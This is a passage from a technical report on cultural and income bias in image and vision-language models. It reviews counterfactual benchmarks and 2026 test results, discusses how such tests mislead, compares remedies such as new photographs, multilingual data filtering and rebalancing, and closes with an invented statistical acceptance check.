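The conclusions are also limited because the Western and East Asian questions came mostly from different tests, and every version had trained on material about COCO photographs. Bhatia and colleagues also list A-OKVQA among LLaVA-1.5's training data, so some of the "Western bias" on questions may only mean that A-OKVQA was easier or more familiar. This affects the size of each ratio more than the difference between the two language models. But that difference comes from comparing only one pair, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2,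 which were made by different companies and surely differ in more than their mix of languages.

### Keeping the person and changing the setting

In ordinary photographs, the person and the place change together. If a model describes a woman outside a mosque differently from a man outside a church, the cause could be the building, the clothes, the face or the gender. Counterfactual images solve this problem by showing the same person in different settings.

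*Cultural counterfactuals*, a summary by the technology company Thoughtworks of its own research paper, describes a collection of nearly 60,000 such images. The researchers generated 7,200 pictures of people of varied race, age and gender, and took real photographs of places without people. They then used image-editing software to put each person into several places.

| What changes | Settings | Sets | Images |
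| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Shinto, Hindu, Buddhist | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | France, Germany, Morocco, South Africa, Brazil, US, China, India | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Income | Low, middle, high | 2,499 | 7,497 |

The researchers collected more than nine million responses from five open models: Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, InternVL3, LLaVA 1.6 and Molmo. Some prompts asked for a number, such as a suitable salary or rent. The score for a setting *c* is its average distance from the mean of each set:

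$$D_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(x_{s,c} - \bar{x}_s\right)$$

Here $x_{s,c}$ is the number the model gives for setting *c* in set *s*, $\bar{x}_s$ is the average over all settings in that set, and *S* is the collection of sets. Suppose a model suggests a salary of $62,000 for a woman outside a church, $59,000 outside a temple and $56,000 outside a mosque. The average is $59,000, so the mosque's score from this set is −$3,000.

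Backgrounds caused statistically significant changes in the suggested salaries and rents, but the effect of a given background varied by model. Toxic text was concentrated on certain religions and low-income settings. Some backgrounds also made models refuse to answer much more often, which can make a model look less toxic than it is. The summary does not include the size of the salary or rent differences, so it is unclear how much they would matter to a user.

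An answer that changes with the image isn't always biased. Wages and rents are lower in India than in Germany, so a model that suggests a lower figure when shown an Indian street may be right. The religious settings are better evidence of bias, although a mosque may also indicate a particular country.

The image filtering also skews the test toward settings that a model can easily identify, which are likely to be the most stereotypical ones. The researchers removed the person from each picture, had a version of Qwen2.5-VL identify the setting, and discarded the picture if the model was wrong. This also gives an advantage to one of the tested models, a smaller Qwen2.5-VL, which the summary describes as one of the more culturally aware.

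Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, had models judge the moral, ethical and political values of the same person in different settings. To assess accuracy, they compared the variation across 4.8 million outputs with two large international surveys of people's values. Three patterns of bias recurred in several models.

They also tested whether the text or the picture had more influence on the answers. The text mattered most for nationality, while the picture had a strong influence for religion and income. A test that only described a person's religion in words would therefore miss much of the effect of a photograph of a temple.

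### Results in 2026

The scores from 2021 and 2024 are badly out of date. *PUMA* (2026), a Polish test from August, shows how fast models have improved on pictures from one country:

| Score out of 100 | History and culture | Contemporary life | Geography and environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82 | 79 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 83 | 85 |
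| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 26 | 53 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash made less than half as many mistakes as a model two generations older. Differences between companies were just as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst on contemporary life, perhaps because books and encyclopedias contain more about a country's castles than about its corner shops.

Models do much worse at judging behaviour. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either three koi or four. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. The model is told the country and has to classify each picture as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly, which random guessing would do 11% of the time.

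Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 25.3%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, scored 23.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%. Results were worst for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and better for Western Europe and South America. The models were worse at recognising offensive behaviour than at recognising meaningful behaviour.

Yerukola and colleagues then replaced the pictures with descriptions, such as chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice. GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's rose to 40.8%. The researchers conclude that models have some trouble seeing the relevant detail but more trouble judging it. The descriptions direct attention to that detail, so the rise makes the visual part of the problem look larger than it is. The conclusion about judgement is stronger, because the best model still failed on more than half the pairs with this help.

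None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, so the results don't show the limits of current models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70 on PUMA's history and culture pictures, 12 points below its successor, so newer models might well do better on NormViz too.

Misreading an image can also be dangerous. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes a photograph of camphor cubes paired with the question "Can I eat this?" in Tamil. Camphor is common in Hindu worship and poisonous to eat. All three frontier models tested, which the paper doesn't name, mistook the cubes for sugar. The shared mistake suggests a gap in the kind of data that all three companies use, though one photograph isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

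### How these tests can mislead

Most of these tests use a country as a stand-in for a culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) objects that this hides ethnic, religious and linguistic differences within countries, and cites a test that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Yerukola and colleagues defend countries as a practical starting point, since photographs often come with a location. Using countries is reasonable for finding large gaps, but a question that a Tamil Hindu wrote about India may be unfamiliar to a Naga Christian. A wrong answer to it doesn't necessarily show that a model is poor at reading images from India in general.

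Models can also identify the country in an image without recognising the cultural items it shows. In *IndiaCultureVL-Bench*, four small open models named the country correctly for 84% to 99.9% of 100 generated images, but often couldn't name a tabla, a kathak dance or a lassi. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2026) reports that adding a foreign flag to a picture caused large drops in accuracy. In one example, a Brazilian flag drew a model's attention away from a dish of adobo. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *World in a Frame*, point out that items from several cultures often share a scene. A model that recognises a dish from its surroundings will do worse in a mixed setting, such as a London restaurant, than on tidy test pictures.

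Models can answer some questions about culturally specific images without seeing the image. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), 12 models averaged 54% on questions about everyday culture from text alone and 70% with an image. *Beyond Words Alone* (2026) tested the translation of culturally specific text. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an effective translation 72% of the time without the picture and 81% with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 78% and 83% of the time. An auditor who reports only the higher figure credits the image with what the model could do from text alone. MaRVL avoids this problem because each statement is true of some image pairs and false of others.

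Multiple-choice options can also hint at the right answer. A model with no knowledge of youtiao may still choose it because the other three options are obviously wrong. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test in African languages, therefore also includes questions without answer options.

Stereotyped pictures are harder to avoid. Annotators who have to find an image that represents their country tend to choose a festival over a bus stop, and GD-VCR's instructions encouraged this. About 93% of NormViz's images are wholly or partly computer-generated, because real photographs of the right behaviour were hard to find. Three leading models scored 2 to 21 points lower on the real photographs, on a 100-point scale, so high scores on generated images may not carry over to photographs that people take.

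Answer keys also contain mistakes. *JAMMEval* (2026) corrected the Japanese part of CVQA, which raised the models' average accuracy from 62.6% to 65.3% without any change to the models. Many of Gemini 3 Pro's remaining errors on the corrected version came from a lack of knowledge about Japan.

An average score can hide a place where a model does badly, even within a region. *When East Asia Loses Its Names* examines captions for Chinese, Japanese and Korean artefacts and finds that models tend to assign items from a less represented country to a better-known neighbour. A model could therefore score well for "East Asia" overall but poorly for Korea.

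Cultural bias can also appear in models that rate other models' work. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares ratings of AI-written illustrated stories by members of five African communities with ratings by five models. GPT-5.5's scores differed from local people's by +3 points for the Hausa, 0 for the amaXhosa, −15 for the Kikuyu, −4 for the Luo and +36 for the Xichangana. The average difference of +4 hides the large errors for the Kikuyu and Xichangana. All five models overrated the Xichangana stories, by 36 to 45 points. The four local raters gave those stories an average of 24.5, but they agreed with each other less than the raters in any other community did, so the exact gap is uncertain.

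## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

An auditor who finds a gap can recommend new photographs, looser filtering of web data, a different balance of groups, or different prompts. These remedies require anything from a few minutes' work to a complete new training run.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New photographs | What the model learns to recognise | About $1 a picture, plus a short round of training | Large gains, but smaller on photographs from another source |
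| Looser filtering | Which web pictures and captions the model learns from | Training from scratch, often for longer | Large gains on landmarks, small ones on household objects |
| Rebalancing | How often each group appears | Labels for people, and discarded or repeated pictures | Equal totals can leave a group tied to certain settings |
| Prompting | The question put to the model | Almost nothing | Mixed results, limited by what the model has already learned |

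### Adding photographs

The most striking gain came from fine-tuning on Dollar Street photographs. According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the best of seven networks trained on ImageNet barely passed 20% accuracy in the poorest quartile of homes. After the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet, a common type of image network, on a selection of these photographs, its accuracy was 70% or more in every quartile.

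Other summaries describe this gain differently. MLCommons, which hosts the dataset, reports a 50% improvement for poorer homes, which fits a rise from 20% to 70% only if it means percentage points. Harvard SEAS, the engineering school of one of the researchers, reports 65% more correct identifications than commonly used networks and doesn't limit that figure to poorer homes. Quoting the accuracies themselves is safest.

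The choice of baseline makes the gain look large. Fine-tuning exposed the ResNet to images of poorer homes, but also to Dollar Street's labels and its photographers' framing. A fairer baseline would be the same ResNet fine-tuned on the same number of Dollar Street photographs from rich homes. If that version reached 50% in the poorest quartile, only the remaining 20 points would come from training on images of poorer homes.

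Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with GeoDE, because they also tested the result on a different collection. They compared two training sets of 38,353 pictures each. One came entirely from ImageNet, while GeoDE supplied 29,820 (78%) of the pictures in the other.

| Tested on | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GeoDE, all regions | 66.9% | 87.8% | 20.9 |
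| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 |
| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 |
| Dollar Street, 13 kinds of object | 60% | 69% | 9 |

Accuracy on European pictures rose by 20 points, although ImageNet already has plenty of pictures from Europe. Most of the improvement on GeoDE must therefore come from learning GeoDE's style of photograph. The gain on Dollar Street is less than half as large, but it is a better guide to what the model learned about objects from the new pictures. That gain shrinks to about seven points if every kind of object counts equally.

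Accuracy on Dollar Street fell for some objects, from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves. GeoDE's definition of a stove excludes wood and charcoal stoves, which may explain the drop for stoves.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, adding pictures from one region at a time. Each region had 4,970 training pictures, enough to replace 13% of the ImageNet set. They used accuracy on European pictures as a control for GeoDE's style. Accuracy rose in Europe too, but by less than in the region that supplied the pictures, so the regional content helped. The gains hadn't levelled off at the largest amount.

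The new photographs should resemble those that the model's users will take, because pictures from a different source are a poor substitute. It took 3,000 GeoDE pictures to improve a model's performance on Dollar Street as much as 250 of Dollar Street's own pictures did. In the other direction, all 4,788 Dollar Street pictures of the same objects improved performance on GeoDE less than 250 GeoDE pictures did.

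GeoDE cost $1.08 per picture, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, 4,970 pictures would cost about $5,400, and replacing all 123,287 of COCO's publicly captioned photographs would cost about $133,000. Neither estimate includes the cost of writing captions.

### What filters remove

Web data costs far less per picture, but dataset builders usually filter it. An English-only filter discards every image-text pair whose text is in another language, including most of the pictures that people in Brazil or Indonesia have taken and described for each other.

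A quality filter can have much the same effect even if it has no rule about language. It typically keeps the pairs with the highest CLIP scores. CLIP learned from English text, so an accurate Japanese caption can score below a mediocre English one. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024), English made up about a third of a raw web collection but most of what a quality filter ranked highest.

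Translating the captions before filtering deals with that problem, but not with the lower scores that CLIP gives to photographs of poor homes.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* compares models trained on three collections of 5 billion image-text pairs, one selected with CLIP, one with another quality filter and one at random. The CLIP-filtered collection gave the best results on Western-centred tests, but both filtered collections did worse than the random one on tests of cultural diversity. All three were in English, so language can't explain the difference.

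### Training without the English filter

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model: one on English image-text pairs only, one on pairs in all languages, and one on pairs in all languages with the text translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion pairs, and trained three models of each kind to measure how much results vary from run to run.

The English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal. The model trained on all languages identified both correctly.

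Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a larger model in *MetaCLIP 2*. They also trained it for 2.3 times as long, so that it saw as many English pairs as the English-only model, in addition to the pairs in other languages.

| Accuracy | No Filter: English only | No Filter: all languages, translated | MetaCLIP 2: English only | MetaCLIP 2: all languages, same training | MetaCLIP 2: all languages, 2.3 times the training |
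| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 49.5% | 52.8% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 37.9% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | 80.4% | 79.5% | 81.3% |
| COCO, finding a picture's caption | 59.3% | 54.0% | – | – | – |

Landmarks improved by far the most in both studies. One likely reason is that people often name a famous building when they post a picture of it, whereas few people post and label pictures of the stove in a home with an income of $50 a month, so removing a filter can't recover many of those.

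The household tests don't support the description, in Meta's (2025) summary of the project, of the gains in cultural understanding as consistent. With the longer training, the Dollar Street score rose by 0.7 points and the GeoDE score didn't change. Pouget and colleagues' margins for Dollar Street were between 0.3 and 0.7 points with three runs of each model, so a difference of 0.7 could easily be noise.

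Translation also mattered in *No Filter*. Without it, the model trained on all languages scored 0.3 points above the English-only model on Dollar Street and 0.2 on GeoDE, both within the margins of error.

Accuracy changed more for poor homes than the average shows. With English data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% for the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap narrowed to 27.4 points. Part of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on pictures from North America and Europe, while accuracy rose on those from Africa and South America.

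Nguyen and colleagues found gains on Western-centred tests too. They started with 128 million image-text pairs from the web, translated all the text into English, and filtered the pairs by how well the text matched the image.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| All languages, filtered without translation | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
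| The same pictures, captions then translated | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| All languages, translated before filtering | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Untranslated and translated selections together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

The order of the steps explains the result. Translating captions after the filter had chosen the pictures lowered both scores, probably because machine translation garbles many web captions. Translating before filtering changed which pictures got through, and only about two thirds were the same as before. The benefit from the new pictures and their captions outweighed the damage done by translation.

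The size of the gain depends on how strict the filter is. Nguyen and colleagues report that translation raised accuracy in Africa by 5.5 points when both methods kept the top 30% of pairs. When each method used its best cut-off, the worst-performing region gained 2.1 points.

A plausible reason ImageNet accuracy rose here but fell in *No Filter* is the amount of English data. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million good English pairs, so almost any decent addition helped. Pouget and colleagues had plenty, and because their amount of training was fixed, every foreign pair replaced an English one. The results in *MetaCLIP 2* fit this explanation, since ImageNet accuracy fell when the amount of training stayed the same and rose when it increased. A smaller model still lost 0.7 points despite the longer training, so avoiding the loss took both a larger model and more training.

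Removing the filter also requires care. In small-scale tests, Chuang and colleagues kept a web pair only if its text contained an entry from a list of concepts, and they limited the number of pairs for each common concept. Using one combined list for all languages cut ImageNet accuracy from 67.5% to 62.1%. Using separate lists and limits for each language raised it to 64.7%. A limit that suits English is too loose for a language with fewer pages, so everyday subjects such as cats and cars crowd out the rest.

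Pouget and colleagues also tested a compromise that takes less compute, training on translated worldwide data for most of the run and on English data for the last sixth. ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, almost the same as with English data alone, and landmark accuracy was 45.9%, which kept a little over a third of the gain on landmarks. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start, with five parts English to one part worldwide, gave the same ImageNet accuracy and slightly higher landmark accuracy (46.4%). But mixing requires training a new model, which takes over 12 times as much compute as a short final stage of fine-tuning.

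*SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026), a small model for South-East Asian languages, needed a similar mixture of data. Regional data improved searches in the seven languages tested, and a general web collection helped to preserve broader recognition.

### More data without a better mixture

Collecting more image-caption pairs from the web does little to improve accuracy on images from poorer homes. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* increased the number of different pairs from 10 billion to 100 billion while keeping the amount of training the same. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 52.6% on Dollar Street and from 59.9% to 61.2% on landmarks. Results on ImageNet and COCO barely changed.

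The paper's conclusion that more data reduces disparities is only partly true. The largest model's gap between the richest and poorest homes was 32.2 points with 1 billion pairs, 33.0 with 10 billion and 32.1 with 100 billion. The gap narrowed for the smallest model and widened slightly for the middle one. Regional gaps on GeoDE shrank between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, but were only 3 to 6 points to begin with.

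Changing the mixture of languages was more effective. Seven languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Hindi, made up 0.8% of the data. Raising each to 1% markedly improved searches in those languages and slightly worsened searches in the more common ones.

### Why equal numbers aren't enough

Adding data didn't correct gender bias either. When the researchers had the same models label random ImageNet pictures either "male" or "female", the models labeled 83% to 88% of them "male", regardless of the amount of training data.

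The obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of women and men, but this can strengthen other skews. Suppose a collection has 900 pictures of people in kitchens or playing sport:

| Pictures (all numbers invented) | Men in kitchens | Women in kitchens | Men playing sport | Women playing sport | Women's share of kitchens | Men's share of sport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 200 | 240 | 400 | 60 | 55% | 87% |
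| Equal totals | 100 | 240 | 200 | 60 | 71% | 77% |
| Equal in each setting | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 50% |

Removing half the pictures of men makes the totals equal, at 300 each, but raises women's share of the kitchen pictures from 55% to 71%. A model trained on the new set may therefore be more likely to guess "woman" when a picture shows a kitchen.

Balancing each setting separately removes both links but discards 380 of the 900 pictures. The activities shown or the caption wording may still differ by gender, and a leakage test can detect such differences.

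Skin colour is harder to balance because there are fewer pictures to work with. Zhao and colleagues found only 226 images of darker-skinned women in the part of COCO they labelled. At COCO's average of 3.5 kinds of object per image, that is an average of about ten images for each of the 80 categories. New photographs are the better remedy, because cutting every other group to that number would leave almost no data, and repeating the same ten pictures would teach the model about the women in them rather than about darker-skinned women in general.

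Balancing the pictures also leaves the captions unchanged. If writers mention race mainly for darker-skinned people, a collection with more darker-skinned people will contain more captions that mention race. Equalizer changed the training penalties instead, which avoids discarding pictures. It reduced wrong gender words but made the rest of the captions more predictable by gender.

### When a prompt is enough

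A better prompt can help if the model has learned to tell two things apart but the current wording doesn't bring out the difference. In *No Filter*, the model trained on untranslated text scored 46.2% when landmarks were named in English, about three points below the model trained on translations. Pouget and colleagues then left the text out and trained a simple classifier to guess the country from the image network's output, with at most 25 example pictures per country. On GeoDE, the two models scored 37.1% and 36.5%, against 23.2% for the English-only model. The untranslated model's image network had evidently learned just as much about places, so its weakness on landmarks probably came from the English names.

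An auditor can use the same method to choose a remedy. If a simple classifier trained on the image network's output for a few labelled pictures can separate charcoal stoves from campfires, the network already distinguishes them. Better wording may then be enough, or the auditor may need to retrain only the last layer, which turns that output into labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues got their gains from GeoDE by retraining only this layer. If the classifier also fails, the model probably needs new pictures.

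Prompts are easy to change, but the effects can be hard to predict, so every prompt change needs the same checks as a change of data. Describing an object's function narrowed the income gap but lowered overall recall, and adding a few sample pictures reversed the direction of one model's gender bias. Prompting in Chinese helped most when the underlying language model had been trained on plenty of Chinese text.

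### Why COCO and ImageNet can give the wrong verdict

A team that looked only at ImageNet and COCO would have rejected the translated worldwide model in *No Filter*. It lost 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.3 at finding the caption for a COCO photograph, but gained on all the culturally diverse classification tests. Across more than 40 models, Pouget and colleagues found that there was generally a trade-off between the two kinds of score.

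Pictures from outside the West count for so little in the standard tests that an overall score can hide an improvement on them. Suppose 95% of a test's pictures come from Western countries and 5% from elsewhere. A new model raises accuracy on the 5% from 50% to 65% but lowers it on the rest from 80% to 79%. Its overall score drops from 78.5% to 78.3%, even though accuracy rose 15 points on pictures from the countries where most of the world's people live.

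Using only COCO's English captions as references can further lower the score of a model that mentions what Japanese writers mention. The version of GIT that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on translated Japanese captions scored 0.27 on SPICE against other translated Japanese captions, but 0.23 against English ones.

Multilingual tests can also fail to show the gain. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between their models on Crossmodal when the captions were in English or translated into it. Many of Crossmodal's pictures from outside the West appear to be tourists' photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars.

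A lower COCO score can still be a real loss for users in North America and Europe. The auditor should check which pictures the new model gets wrong before dismissing the drop as a fault of the benchmark.

### A worked acceptance check

In this invented example, a team has fine-tuned a model on new photographs of household objects and must decide whether to release it. Before running any tests, the auditor sets four conditions:

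1. Accuracy rises in the group that did worst, by more than chance would explain.
2. The results rule out a loss of more than five points in any group.
3. Average accuracy across the groups doesn't fall.
4. Accuracy on ImageNet falls by no more than one point.

The test uses 200 homes, 50 from each income group, with ten photographs per home. None of the homes appear in the training pictures, and different photographers took the test pictures, so the model can't succeed by recognising a familiar room or style.

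The auditor runs both versions of the model on the same pictures and calculates the change in accuracy for each home. For group *g*, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\bar{d}_g \pm 2\,\frac{s_g}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where $\bar{d}_g$ is the average change, $s_g$ is the standard deviation of the changes between homes, and $n_g$ is the number of homes. Using the number of photographs instead would make the interval too narrow, because pictures from one home tend to be easy or hard together. In the poorest group the average change is 12 points and the standard deviation is 28, so the interval is 12 ± 2 × 28/√50, or about 4 to 20.

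| Income group (all numbers invented) | Before | After | Change | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorest | 40% | 52% | +12 | +4 to +20 |
| Second | 55% | 60% | +5 | −1 to +11 |
| Third | 68% | 69% | +1 | −3 to +5 |
| Richest | 76% | 74% | −2 | −6 to +2 |
| Average | 59.8% | 63.8% | +4 | |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 69.8% | −0.6 | |

The model meets three of the conditions. The worst group has clearly improved, the average has risen, and the loss on ImageNet is within the limit. But the interval for the richest homes extends to a loss of six points, so the model doesn't yet meet the second condition.

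This means that 50 homes are too few to rule out a loss of more than five points for richer homes. It doesn't show that the model has become worse for them. If the estimate stayed at −2, testing about 90 homes would narrow the interval enough to rule out a loss that large, and would take far fewer resources than training another model.

The gap between the richest and poorest homes fell from 36 points to 22, but the auditor didn't require a smaller gap, because the gap can also shrink when results for rich homes get worse.

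When an audit compares many groups, one will always come last, even if the model is equally good at recognizing pictures from all of them. To measure how much accuracy varies by chance, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly divided GeoDE's pictures into six groups, 500 times, and recorded the differences in accuracy between the groups. A region's result is notable only if it falls outside that range. For household photographs, the auditor should keep all the pictures from each home together when forming the random groups.

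The intervals in the table account only for variation in the choice of homes. Retraining the model with a different random seed would also change the results slightly. The team should therefore repeat the fine-tuning at least three times, as Pouget and colleagues did with their models, and check every run against the conditions.
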